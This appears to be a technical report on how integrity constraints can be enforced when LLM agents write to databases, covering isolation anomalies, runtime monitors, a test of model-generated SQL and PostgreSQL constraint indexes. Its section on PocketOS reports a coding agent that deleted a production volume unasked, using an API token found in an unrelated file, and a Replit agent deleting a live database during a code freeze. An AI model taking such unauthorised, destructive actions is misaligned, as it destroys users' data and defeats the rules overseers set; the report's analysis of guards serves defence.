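# Runtime enforcement of data-integrity constraints on LLM agents that write to databases

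## Integrity constraints, agents that write, and the places a guard can act

An integrity constraint is a condition that the data in a database must satisfy to be valid. A university might require that no two students share an ID number, or that no instructor advise more than five students. Programmers have long put many such conditions in application code, the software between the users and the database. For example, a web form can reject a sixth advisee before anything is written to the database. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) often bypass that layer. In an LLM agent, the model chooses actions step by step and the surrounding software carries them out. Those actions now include inserting, updating and deleting rows in live databases, often through SQL (the standard language of relational databases) that the model writes for a single task. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When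 the Application Layer Is Disposable*, argue that the database is then the only component that outlasts the individual writers, and so the only place for a durable statement of what counts as valid data. They allow one alternative, which is standard middleware that every write must pass through.

A write action is any step by an agent that changes stored data. A guard is a mechanism outside the model that checks write actions and may allow, change, delay or block them. What a guard can achieve depends on the kind of constraint, what other writers are doing at the same time, and where the guard sits between the user's prompt and the stored row.

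### Kinds of constraint

A small schema can illustrate the range of integrity constraints. One table holds each instructor's ID, email address and active-duty flag. Another holds each student's ID, email address, number of credits, status (applicant, enrolled or graduated) and advisor's ID. The example simplifies the one in Kalumin and Deshpande, which is also the source of the cap of five advisees per advisor.

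A key identifies a row, so every student must have a student ID and no two may share one. A single-row check restricts the values within one row, for example by requiring that credits not be negative. A foreign key links tables, so that every advisor ID in the student table matches an existing instructor. Common databases enforce all of these natively once a designer declares them. PostgreSQL, an open-source database, also offers exclusion constraints, which prevent any two rows of a table from conflicting under a chosen comparison. They can prevent overlapping bookings of the same room, for example.

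Even these constraints have edge cases that matter when a model writes the SQL. According to the *Constraints* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, a check passes when its condition evaluates to null, so the rule on credits admits a student with no credits value unless the designer also declares the column NOT NULL. Foreign keys also have a rule for deletions. RESTRICT blocks the deletion of an instructor who still has advisees, while CASCADE lets the same statement delete the students too and leaves the database valid.

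The advisor cap is harder because checking it requires counting student rows. A rule that email addresses be unique across students and instructors is also harder, since a UNIQUE declaration covers only one table. Kalumin and Deshpande add functional dependencies, for example that everyone with the same role must have the same access profile. A single-row check cannot express any of these rules, because PostgreSQL evaluates a CHECK only when someone inserts or updates that row. Suppose a designer worked around this limit and added a condition that a student's advisor be on active duty. If the instructor later went on leave, the student's row would not change, so the check would not run and the database would violate the condition without reporting an error.

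Some conditions restrict how a row may change. For example, a student may move from applicant to enrolled but never from graduated back to applicant. Each row is valid on its own, so a check must compare the old row with the new one. Other conditions depend on earlier events, such as a rule that a signed consent form may have to exist before anyone assigns an advisor. PostgreSQL has no declaration for such rules. A designer can write a trigger, a procedure that the database runs whenever a table changes, but then the rule exists only as code.

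Finally, a condition may concern where a value came from. For example, the credits figure must come from the registrar's transcript, not an email from the student. The number 120 looks the same in both cases, so a guard cannot determine from the row alone whether the write was valid. It also needs a record of the value's origin, which ordinary tables do not keep.

*Don't go gaga with GIGO* (2024) describes how to check conditions on the state of the data. Given a database D that satisfies a set of constraints Γ, and an update U, the check must determine whether the updated database D^U still satisfies Γ (written D^U ⊨ Γ). A post-test executes the update, tests the new state, and rolls the update back if the test fails. A pre-test predicts the result by evaluating a different condition on the old state. For example, if an instructor may have at most five advisees and an update gives instructor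 7 one more, the post-test checks that she now has at most five, while the pre-test checks that she had at most four before the update. A guard can run a pre-test before the write reaches the database. But a pre-test gives the right answer only if the old state is still current when the write lands, and only if whoever derived the test foresaw everything the update would do.

### Codd's rule and the fate of SQL assertions

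Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model, wanted every integrity constraint in one place. In 1985 he published rules defining what counts as a relational system. Rule 10 requires that designers be able to state constraints in the database's own language and store them in its catalog, which describes the database's structure, rather than in application programs. In remarks collected in BRCommunity's *In His Own Words; A Tribute to E.F. Codd*, he said one benefit was that constraints would use the same high-level language as queries.

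The 1992 SQL standard provided the command CREATE ASSERTION, which declares a condition that the database must keep true and that may contain queries over several tables. Hardly any vendor implemented the command. In May 2016, Koppelaars (2016) told users on Oracle's forum, in *SQL Assertions / Declarative multi-row constraints*, that the company was still only considering it. Oracle now supports assertions, starting with release 23.26.1 of its database, and Kalumin and Deshpande know of no other major system that does.

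The reasons came up again in early 2026, when Magueta, in *CREATE ASSERTION*, offered to start on a patch for PostgreSQL. The developer Tom Lane replied that "everyone who has looked at that has run away screaming", citing performance, complexity and the potential for deadlocks (quoted by Wildish, 2026, in *CREATE ASSERTION*). He also pointed out that, as the standard reads, anyone who may read a table could block all updates to it by creating an assertion that those updates would violate.

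Wildish sketched a partial answer to the performance problem in the thread that Magueta had opened. A naive implementation would re-evaluate the whole assertion after every change to any table it mentions. A better one first works out which changes could make the condition false, then tests only the rows those changes concern. With the advisor cap, for example, deleting a student or changing an email address can never break the rule. The database needs to test the rule only when a student is added with an advisor or changes advisor, and it can do so by counting the advisees of the instructor who gained one. Concurrency is harder to handle. The method is sound when transactions run as if one at a time, but few databases run that way in practice, and Oracle's engineers had to work out a separate scheme for the weaker setting that most people use.

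Oracle's *CREATE ASSERTION* is narrower than the standard. It rules out aggregate functions, GROUP BY and HAVING, so a designer cannot write the advisor cap as a count. The documented syntax appears to permit a workaround that joins six copies of the student table and requires that no six different students share an advisor. This would work for a cap of five but be impractical for a cap of two hundred.

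### Two writers at once

A transaction is a group of statements that takes effect as a whole or not at all. It ends with a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or with a rollback, which discards them. Databases run many transactions at once, and the isolation level determines how far concurrent transactions can affect one another. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* describes three distinct levels in that system:

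- Read Committed, the default, in which each query returns the data that other transactions had committed when the query began.
- Repeatable Read, in which every query in a transaction works from one fixed snapshot. Researchers know this implementation as snapshot isolation.
- Serializable, in which the result must equal that of running the committed transactions one after another in some order.

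The weaker levels permit an anomaly that matters a lot for integrity constraints. Suppose instructor 7 has four advisees, and two agents each want to assign her another student. Both follow the rule and count her advisees first.

| Step | Transaction 1 (assigns Ana) | Transaction 2 (assigns Ben) | Committed advisees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts instructor 7's advisees: 4 | | 4 |
| 2 | 4 is below 5, so sets Ana's advisor to 7 | | 4 |
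| 3 | | Counts instructor 7's advisees: 4 | 4 |
| 4 | | 4 is below 5, so sets Ben's advisor to 7 | 4 |
| 5 | Commits | | 5 |
| 6 | | Commits | 6 |

At step 3 Ana's assignment does not yet count, because Transaction 1 has not committed. Both checks pass, both were correct on the data they read, and instructor 7 ends up with six advisees. Had the two transactions run in sequence, the second would have counted five and stopped. The database does not detect the conflict because it checks for transactions that write the same row, and these wrote different rows. This is called write skew. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, which defined it in 1995, used the example of two bank accounts that may each go negative as long as their sum does not. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) uses two doctors who each check that the other is on call and then both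 go off duty. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) reduces the case to two numbers, x and y, which both start at 1 and whose sum must stay above zero. Two transactions each check the sum and then lower a different one.

The simplest remedy is to declare the constraint to the database where its type allows, because the database then enforces it at any isolation level, as Ports and Grittner note. PostgreSQL has no way to declare the cap, but a designer can force the two transactions to conflict. Both can lock instructor 7's row before counting, or the instructor table can hold a running total of advisees that every assignment must increase, with a single-row check that the total not exceed five. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) recommends such techniques to customers of Amazon's distributed database because it offers nothing stronger than snapshot isolation. These techniques work only if every writer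 follows them, and an agent that issues a plain UPDATE without taking the lock or changing the total bypasses them.

Serializable isolation requires less work from each writer. PostgreSQL's version lets transactions proceed on snapshots, tracks which of them read data that another then changed, and aborts one when the pattern could produce an anomaly. In its developers' own benchmarks, the overhead was under 7% relative to snapshot isolation. Every transaction that touches the constraint has to run at this isolation level, and the application has to retry any that abort.

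Ports and Grittner built PostgreSQL's Serializable isolation level partly for users who could not feasibly check every pair of transactions for write skew. At the Wisconsin Court System, one of their motivating cases, more than 20 full-time programmers wrote queries against hundreds of tables, and software frameworks generated more. Ad hoc queries, such as those an administrator types by hand, cannot be checked this way at all because nobody has them in advance. An agent may write nothing but ad hoc queries. It also tends to widen the gap between check and write. If it counts advisees in one tool call and assigns the student in the next, the two steps may well be separate transactions. Serializable isolation then does not connect them, because it allows a serial order in which two agents both count before either writes. Any change that someone else makes between the agent's read and its write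 is then a race, whatever the isolation level.

### Monitors that stop or alter a program

If the database cannot enforce a condition, another mechanism has to stand between the agent and the data. The theory of such mechanisms predates LLMs. A monitor runs alongside a program, receives each action before it takes effect, and determines whether the program may continue. In the simplest model, the security automaton that Fred Schneider described in 2000, the monitor has a set of states. Each permitted action moves it to a next state, and if the current state has no transition for an action, the monitor halts the program. Two states are enough to enforce the rule that consent must be recorded before an advisor is assigned. The first state, with no consent on file, has no transition for assigning an advisor. Recording the consent form moves the monitor to the second state, which has a transition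 for the assignment.

Monitors that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, and any execution that violates it does so at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterward. "No instructor ever has six advisees" is a safety property, but "Every provisional assignment is eventually confirmed or cancelled" is not, because a pending assignment might still be confirmed or cancelled later.

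Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later introduced edit automata, monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. Such a monitor can withhold a series of actions and release them once the series proves acceptable. A database transaction allows much the same thing, because its changes can be rolled back until commit.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applies runtime enforcement to LLM agents through a small rule language. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to test, and an enforcement. In one example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, have an LLM re-examine the situation, or invoke a different action, which edit automata can do but security automata cannot. *AGENTSPEC* reports that its rules prevented over 90% of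 unsafe executions by code-writing agents, with overheads in milliseconds. The tests covered code, household robots and driving, but not database constraints. A rule for the advisor cap would have to query the database to test its condition, and the result could be out of date before the write arrived.

A guard helps only if every write passes through it, a property called complete mediation. A check inside the tool `assign_advisor` does not provide this if the agent can also call `run_sql` or open its own connection with a password it found in a configuration file. Codd's Rule 12 requires the same thing inside the database by forbidding any low-level interface that bypasses the constraints. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the property a precondition for running an operation. Its system examines each route by which the operation could leave a lasting change,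 and runs it only if the system can observe or block every route.

### The path of one write

A registrar types "Make Dr Okafor Ana's advisor." The model reads the request and a description of the schema, and may query the database to see how many advisees Okafor has. It then emits a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software will execute. The call might use a narrow tool, as in `assign_advisor(student=31, instructor=7)`, or it might send an arbitrary statement to a general SQL tool.

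The tool call is the first enforcement point, or place where a guard can act. A guard here can use the registrar's words and the agent's earlier steps, and it can ask the registrar a question before the call runs. It has access to the call's name and arguments, but not its effects.

The tool then produces SQL, here an UPDATE that sets the advisor to 7 where the student ID is 31, and sends it to the database under some account. A guard at this point can examine which tables and rows the statement will touch, and can rewrite it. If the model forgot the WHERE clause, the statement would assign every student in the university to Dr Okafor. That mistake is visible in the SQL, even though "assign an advisor" looked harmless one step earlier. Databases also check most declared constraints here. The boundary between this point and the previous one is becoming somewhat less strict, since Oracle's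 *Data Integrity* describes single-row checks that a designer can mark as PRECHECK so that software outside the database can test them too.

Executing the statement may cause further changes through triggers and cascading deletions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has full approval to mark an invoice as paid, but a trigger also adds a notification that nobody approved, and the call still returns success. Just before commit, all of these changes are in place and can still be reversed, so a guard at commit can test the complete result. Some constraints can only be checked at that point. In an example from Oracle, one rule requires every department to have an employee, and a foreign key requires every employee's department to exist. Whichever row is added first breaks one of the two, so a user can add both only if a check is deferred until commit.

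After a write commits, a guard can no longer prevent it, but can still read the stream of changes and raise an alert, quarantine data or start a repair. By then the agent has received its success message and may have acted on it. Kalumin and Deshpande expect acting after commit to be the only option in some large analytical stores, which have no common point where a system could intercept every write.

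At each of these points the guard also needs a failure action, which can range from writing a log entry to aborting the transaction. A guard that can block has four possible outcomes. It may stop a write that would have broken a constraint. It may let such a write through, which is an unsafe write, as when both checks passed in the timeline above. It may allow a legitimate write, as happens nearly all the time in a well-run system. Benign utility measures this outcome as the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when no attack or violation is present. Or the guard may refuse a legitimate write, which is a wrongful block. Wrongful blocks are one part of over-refusal, in which the system as a whole declines legitimate work. The other part comes from the model, which may refuse a task before any guard is involved.

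PostgreSQL's Serializable isolation level sometimes aborts a transaction that would have done no harm. This kind of wrongful block is mild because the application can run the transaction again. Retrying does not help when the constraint itself is out of date. If the department has agreed that Dr Okafor may take a sixth student this year but nobody has changed the rule, a guard that applies the rule correctly will still block a legitimate assignment.

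## Constraints stated only in instructions: a test of generated SQL and a deleted production database

The easiest way to give an agent a constraint is to put it in the model's instructions. A developer can add "no instructor may have more than five advisees" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request, or to a file of project rules that the agent loads when it starts work. This takes a minute, requires no change to the database, and works even for conditions that no database can express. But the constraint can affect the data only by influencing the model's output, and nothing outside the model checks what is written to the database.

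### Generated SQL with and without the constraints

Kalumin and Deshpande, of the University of Maryland, ran a small test of such sentences in their October 2026 paper. Their schema had separate tables for persons, students and instructors, and for three kinds of content (posts, texts and videos). They chose six constraints that the schema did not declare. Four required values to be unique across tables, covering the IDs and names of content items and the IDs and email addresses of people. The other two were the advisor cap and the rule linking roles to access profiles.

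For each of the six constraints, they described one insert or update, with a literal value for every attribute except the one that the constraint governed. They asked two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, to write the SQL for each operation five times, which makes 60 responses. They did this first without mentioning the constraints and then with all six in the prompt.

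| Response | Constraints not mentioned | All six constraints in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 4 |
| Affects zero rows on a violation, without an error | 0 | 40 |
| Checks first and raises an error on a violation | 0 | 15 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 |

The text in the prompt raised the number of responses containing some check from none to 55 of 60. It is harder to blame the models for the results in the first column, at least for the advisor cap, because no model could have guessed that the limit was five. It is more worrying that no response tested for duplicate IDs, which are a mistake under almost any design.

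Kalumin and Deshpande describe the responses but do not print them, so the SQL below is only an illustration of each kind. In each case the agent is supposed to make instructor 7 the advisor of student 31. A response with no check is a bare update:

```sql
UPDATE student SET advisor_id = 7 WHERE student_id = 31;
```

The most common kind puts the constraint into the condition of the update:

```sql
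UPDATE student SET advisor_id = 7
WHERE student_id = 31
  AND (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student WHERE advisor_id = 7) < 5;
```

If instructor 7 already has five advisees, this statement changes nothing, and PostgreSQL reports zero updated rows rather than an error. The data stay valid, but the agent would get the same result if student 31 did not exist. Unless the agent or its tool checks the row count, the agent may well tell the registrar that Ana has a new advisor. In several cases the model's answer included a warning about a danger of this kind, but the model did not change the code.

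The third kind raises an error:

```sql
DO $$
BEGIN
  IF (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student WHERE advisor_id = 7) >= 5 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'instructor 7 already has five advisees';
  END IF;
  UPDATE student SET advisor_id = 7 WHERE student_id = 31;
END $$;
```

This is better feedback because it identifies the rule the agent ran into. The block also keeps the count and the update in one transaction, but it can still fail through the write skew described earlier if two agents run it at the same moment for different students and both count four advisees. According to PostgreSQL's *Data Consistency Checks at the Application Level*, business rules are very difficult to enforce under Read Committed, the default isolation level, because the view of the data shifts with each statement. Moving the count into the update, as in the previous example, doesn't help, because two such updates can also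 both count four.

Some of the 15 responses that raised errors tried to prevent this with locks. Locking the whole student table against other writers until the transaction ends closes the race, but it makes every other writer wait. One response locked seven of the schema's eight tables to insert a single row of content. Less restrictive options are to lock only the row of instructor 7, or to take an advisory lock, which is a lock on an arbitrary number that affects only programs that request a lock on the same number. A plain update bypasses both of these, and another response to the same advisor scenario used a plain update. One copy of an agent could therefore bypass a lock taken by another copy working from the same prompt.

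Only one of the 60 responses used Serializable isolation with retries, and that remedy depends on the other writers using it too.

The checks also made the code much longer. For the constraint on person IDs, the average response grew from 16 words to 153. Several responses contained placeholders without a warning, which Kalumin and Deshpande say would have silently corrupted the database.

Kalumin and Deshpande write in their abstract that LLM-driven writers violate undeclared constraints "at high rates", but they counted missing or weak checks. They read and classified the SQL without running it against live traffic, so they inferred the races from the code. They chose constraints that the schema did not declare, and the schema lacked even primary keys, which most real schemas declare. The test covered only six scenarios, and the paper gives no breakdown by model or by constraint. They also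 asked only for SQL, whereas a working agent could query the data first, read an error message and try again. They are arguing for their own database mechanism, and they acknowledge that ChatGPT and Claude helped generate the dataset. The safest finding seems to be that the same instruction produced very different code from one response to the next.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 (Live Science, *I violated every principle I was given*), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Most of what is known comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, and from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, both of whom have a stake in the matter. Crane gave his account in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab published a response a few days later, *Your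 AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string that authenticates whoever sends it, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent Railway a single request calling `volumeDelete`, and the volume turned out to hold the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. Abdelwahab confirms the request and that the agent found the token on the user's machine.

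The written rules are less clear than much of the coverage suggests. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reported that the agent had ignored instructions against running destructive or irreversible commands. The rule that Crane published is narrower, beginning "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and giving force pushes and hard resets as examples. Git manages versions of source code, and a request to a hosting provider is not a git command. There also seems to have been a rule against guessing, which fits the case better but relies on the model to detect when it is guessing. Crane says the rules were consistent with Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules, but he quotes them only from the agent's reply when he asked it for an explanation.

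Much of the press made that reply the headline because the agent said it had violated every principle it was given. The reply is weak evidence about why the deletion happened. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, which may not match the process that led to it. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautioned that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it depends heavily on this self-diagnosis.

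Crane and Railway disagree about the token's permissions. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, and he writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that this token had access to the entire account, but that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. They can both be largely right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit which projects and environments a token can reach, while Crane's complaint was also about which operations it can perform. Even the narrowest token that could manage domains in production might have been able to delete the production volume.

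They also differ on backups. Crane found that the backups had disappeared along with the volume. According to the Railway documentation he quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On the Saturday after the deletion, his clients had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up rental cars, so he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every customer's data, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

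The data was later recovered. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware wrote that the restoration was "apparently in full", but Crane did not say in his short post whether anything was missing. Accounts from the first weekend that treat the loss as permanent are out of date, though the rental businesses were still disrupted. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

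### Why database constraints would not have stopped it

No constraint declared in PocketOS's database could have prevented the deletion. Railway removed the storage underneath the database, which never received a DELETE or DROP TABLE statement, so no foreign key, trigger or assertion could take effect.

Constraints might not have helped much even if the agent had deleted the data through SQL. An empty database satisfies most integrity constraints, because most restrict which data may exist together and few require any particular data to exist. If there are no students, no instructor has more than five advisees, no two students share an ID, and no student's advisor is missing from the instructor table. Protection against wholesale deletion requires something else, such as a limit on who may delete or a delay before the deletion becomes final.

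A guard at the tool call could have stopped the request, because the agent sent it as a shell command containing the word `volumeDelete`. But the command identified the volume by an opaque ID that does not show whether it belongs to staging or production, so the guard would have had to look that up or stop every such call. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands like this, but he does not say which ones PocketOS had switched on.

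Railway was in the best position to intervene, since it handles every request to delete a volume. It gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. This was a failure of complete mediation, because the safeguard did not cover every route to deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

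Crane wanted a stronger safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. That would probably have stopped this deletion, but it would also stop legitimate unattended scripts that delete volumes. Abdelwahab points out that automated deployment systems have long relied on the API carrying out any authenticated request. The delay barely affects those scripts, but it protects the data only if somebody notices the mistake within two days.

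Railway is also steering agents away from the raw API by offering coding agents a one-command installation of its command-line tool, a set of written "skills" and a server with predefined tools. Abdelwahab writes that because the server's tools are fixed in advance, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is too strong, because the PocketOS agent found a token in a file and called the API directly, and an agent with access to the server could do the same if it found a token. The Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The distinction hardly matters for a guard, because the agent's real permissions include every credential it can reach.

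### Can an instruction serve as a guard?

Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles destructive operations. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* also distinguished prompts, which can guide what an agent does, from permissions, which determine how much damage it can do.

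PocketOS may have had the wrong instruction. Its git rule, as published, did not cover the call to Railway, whereas a rule against deleting any stored data without approval would have. But agents have also broken rules that seem to have had no such gap. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Like Crane's account, this story comes largely from one customer's posts and the agent's answers to him, so it has the same weaknesses.

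The Maryland test is better evidence on this point because its prompt clearly stated each constraint, and 4 of the 60 responses still contained no check. At that rate, an agent would send about 67 unchecked writes in every thousand. Six artificial scenarios can't establish the rate in real work, and a newer model may do better. But even a low rate is a problem for a constraint that must always hold, particularly when an agent writes all day and a bad write can't be undone.

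Even with better models, whoever writes an instruction would still have to foresee the danger. Crane didn't know that his token could delete volumes, so he would not have thought to write a rule about it. Railway's server could have refused or delayed the deletion whatever he believed about the token. Concurrent writes raise a similar problem, because a model can follow the instruction about the advisor cap exactly and still break the cap in a race.

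Instructions are still useful. A model that knows about the cap will probably attempt fewer invalid assignments, so a guard will have fewer writes to refuse. Kalumin and Deshpande want databases to give agents the constraints in machine-readable form and also to enforce them whatever the agent does. When a database rejects a write, they want it to return the violated constraint and the conflicting values so that the agent can correct its request. They would also let an agent test a transaction without committing it.

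## Constraints enforced inside the database: constraint indexes in PostgreSQL

A constraint that must always hold needs a check that does not depend on the model, and the database is the obvious place for it. PostgreSQL has no way to declare the advisor cap, or to declare that an email address must be unique across several tables, so designers have long handled such constraints with triggers or extra tables. Kalumin and Deshpande propose a constraint index instead and have built a prototype for PostgreSQL.

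### Triggers

For the advisor cap, a designer could attach this trigger to the student table:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION check_advisor_cap() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  PERFORM 1 FROM instructor
    WHERE instructor_id = NEW.advisor_id FOR NO KEY UPDATE;
  IF (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM student
      WHERE advisor_id = NEW.advisor_id) > 5 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'instructor % has five advisees', NEW.advisor_id;
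  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER advisor_cap
  AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE OF advisor_id ON student
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION check_advisor_cap();
```

The count runs after the new assignment, so assigning a sixth advisee raises the exception and cancels the statement. The check also applies when an agent sends a plain UPDATE, which is an advantage over stating the rule in the agent's prompt.

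The PERFORM statement, which is easy to leave out, locks the instructor's row. Without it, two transactions can each count five advisees and commit six. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, demonstrates this failure with a trigger meant to keep at least one officer on duty in every prison. Declared constraints avoid this problem because PostgreSQL checks them against rows that the current transaction could not normally see. Only triggers written in C can do the same. PostgreSQL also offers "constraint triggers", which can wait until commit to run, but the delay only shortens the window for the race.

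Even with the lock, the trigger is safe only at some isolation levels. At Read Committed, it counts advisees from a snapshot taken after it acquires the lock. At Repeatable Read, the transaction's snapshot may be older than the lock, according to PostgreSQL's documentation. The count can then miss an advisee that another transaction has just committed. An agent that writes its own SQL can choose the isolation level, but the trigger can check it and reject the write if the level is unsafe. The same documentation recommends such a check for systems that rely on Serializable.

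Kalumin and Deshpande also object to the extra computation, since every relevant write repeats a query. A check on email addresses, for example, must search every other table that holds them. The designer must also foresee every kind of change that could break the rule. CYBERTEC's trigger runs only on deletions, so it would not check an UPDATE that moved the last officer to another prison.

### Shadow tables

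The main example in Kalumin and Deshpande spreads people over three tables, for students, instructors and everyone else. Each person has a row in exactly one of them, and IDs and email addresses must be unique across all three. A shadow table gathers the two columns in one place:

```sql
CREATE TABLE person_shadow (
  person_id integer PRIMARY KEY,
  email     text UNIQUE
);
```

Every transaction that adds, changes or removes a person must make the matching change in this table, either through triggers or through explicit statements. PostgreSQL then has only two ordinary constraints to enforce on a single table. This is correct even with concurrent writers. If one transaction has inserted a key but not yet committed, the unique index makes another transaction that inserts the same key wait for the outcome, according to the copy of the PostgreSQL manual kept by begriffs open source.

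The drawbacks are mostly in maintenance. PostgreSQL's materialized views, which store the result of a query as a table, need an explicit refresh, so they cannot keep the shadow table current, and someone has to write that code by hand. Adding a constraint means changing the schema and filling the new table from existing data. Removing one means finding every piece of code that maintains the table. Each type of constraint also needs its own design. The advisor cap, for example, needs a table of counts instead of keys. A shadow table can only block writes, so it offers no simple way to test a doubtful constraint on live traffic by measuring how often writers would break it.

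### What a constraint index contains

A constraint index keeps the same few facts as a shadow table, but in shared memory, and combines them with the locks needed to check them safely. For a group of related constraints Γ, Kalumin and Deshpande define it as five components, (S, Ops, L, U, B). For unique IDs and email addresses, they are:

| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary state, S | One object ⟨person_id, email⟩ for each person, with one index that finds it by ID and another that finds it by email |
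| Operations, Ops | Look up an ID, reserve a new ID and email, change an email, remove a person |
| Locks, L | For an insertion, an exclusive lock on the ID and another on the email |
| Undo, U | The inverse of each change, such as removing the entries of a new person or restoring an old email |
| Rebuild procedure, B | A scan of the three tables that recreates the objects and both indexes |

The locks apply to values, not rows. Two transactions that insert ID 31 into different tables touch no common row, but both need the lock on "ID 31", so they conflict. The prototype uses PostgreSQL's advisory locks and takes them in a fixed order, because two transactions that take the same locks in opposite orders can deadlock.

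The auxiliary state S must match the tables, meaning that S = Φ(D) whenever no transaction has a change in progress, where D is the committed data and Φ is the function that computes the auxiliary state from it. Kalumin and Deshpande give three conditions for this. All relevant writes must use the operations, any two conflicting operations must require a common lock, and every tentative change must have an inverse.

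The advisor cap similarly uses a counter for each instructor. Assigning a student raises the instructor's counter if it is below five, and moving a student to another instructor lowers the first instructor's counter and raises the second's.

### Two inserts of the same ID

Each write passes through five stages: acquire, validate, reserve, update, and commit or undo. Suppose one transaction adds Ana as a student while another adds Ben as an instructor, and both people have the ID 31 by mistake.

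| Stage | Transaction 1 (adds Ana) | Transaction 2 (adds Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Locks ID 31 and Ana's email | |
| Acquire | | Requests the lock on ID 31 and waits |
| Validate | Finds no entry for the ID or the email | Waits |
| Reserve | Adds both entries and records how to remove them | Waits |
| Update | Inserts Ana's row into the student table | Waits |
| Commit | Commits, discards the undo record and releases the locks | Obtains the lock on ID 31 |
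| Validate | | Finds Ana's entry, raises an error and aborts |

The validation reads the shared index rather than a snapshot, so Transaction 2 finds Ana's entry even if it began before she was added. A count inside a trigger fails in this case.

If Transaction 1 aborts after reserving the ID, PostgreSQL notifies the extension, which works backwards through the undo record and removes both entries. PostgreSQL releases the locks only after that, and Ben gets the ID. If it released the locks first, Transaction 2 could find a leftover entry for a student who was never added, and the database would wrongly refuse Ben.

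The constraint index does not survive a restart. After PostgreSQL recovers the tables, an administrator's script clears the index and reloads it by scanning all three tables while normal writes are paused.

### How much enforcement costs

Kalumin and Deshpande tested the prototype on PostgreSQL 16, running the server on one machine and the clients on another. The database held about 5.7 million entities. Between 1 and 1,024 clients sent requests, each waiting for a reply before sending the next. They compared six configurations: no enforcement, explicit queries inside each transaction, triggers that run such queries, two designs based on shadow tables, and constraint indexes.

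The table shows selected throughput results in thousands of transactions per second with 256 clients, which was close to the most the system could handle. The last column gives throughput with the constraint index as a share of throughput without enforcement.

| Workload | No enforcement | Triggers with queries | Better shadow-table design | Constraint index | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a person (unique ID and email) | 87.7 | 61.9 | 57.8 | 79.6 | 90.9% |
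| Add a student (same role, same access profile) | 76.7 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 71.5 | 93.2% |
| Change an advisor (at most five advisees) | 49.2 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 38.7 | 78.6% |
| Link a person to a content item (caps on both sides) | 91.9 | 42.8 | 36.6 | 88.1 | 95.9% |
| Add an ID card (unique card number) | 40.5 | 4.8 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 81.4% |
| Mixed operations on several constraints | 52.6 | 15.0 | 37.1 | 44.4 | 84.3% |

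Constraint indexes gave the largest speedup when linking people to content, with each person limited to 20 items and each item to 10 contributors. They were 2.41 times as fast as the better shadow-table design, which had to update two tables of counts for every link. Most speedups were smaller, between 1.09 and 1.54 times. In workloads where constraint indexes did all the enforcement, they reduced throughput by about 1% to 21%, with the largest reduction coming from the advisor cap.

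These multiples leave out the triggers because the triggers ran at Read Committed without locks and could let violations through. Nobody measured a safe trigger. On the advisor workload, the unsafe trigger was only 3% slower than the constraint index. If a row lock or Serializable isolation added little overhead, as Ports and Grittner's benchmarks of Serializable give some reason to hope, a conventional trigger might do nearly as well there. It would not do nearly as well on ID cards, which the test schema stores as arrays inside their owners' rows.

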